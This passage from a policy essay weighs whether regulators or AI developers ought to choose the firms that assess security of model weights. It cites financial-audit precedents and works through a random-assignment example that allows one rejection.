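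A regulator could also order a second assessment when it distrusts the first. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can demand a "skilled person" review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, so an AI version would offer more protection if the regulator always chose. The theft of model weights may leave no trace, so the regulator should also be able to order some reviews at random.

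### Why let developers choose?

Developers can usually hire a firm faster than a committee can. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies average about two months between model releases, so a slow selection process could still be under way when the next model comes out. Delay matters less for the security of model weights, because a developer is unlikely to rebuild its network for each release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's affairs. An administrator could appoint an assessor for three years, so that one was already in place to examine urgent changes.

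A developer also knows its own systems and may be the best judge of which experts understand them. But that knowledge would help it avoid the experts most likely to find its weaknesses. The developer could instead describe the skills it thinks the work requires and let someone else choose among the firms that have them.

Trust is a better argument for letting developers choose their assessors, because an assessor may learn exactly how to steal a developer's most valuable files. Developers may share less with a firm they did not choose, and a firm that sees less will do a worse assessment. Some distrust will be reasonable, for example if a firm has leaked secrets before or also works closely with a competitor. A developer may also have concerns that it cannot prove.

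An administrator could assign an assessor at random after letting the developer reject one qualified firm without giving a reason. Suppose one of four qualified firms is known to be lenient. A developer with a free choice could hire that firm every time. A random draw among all four would give the developer a 25% chance of getting the lenient firm, and rejecting the strictest firm first would raise that chance to only 33%.
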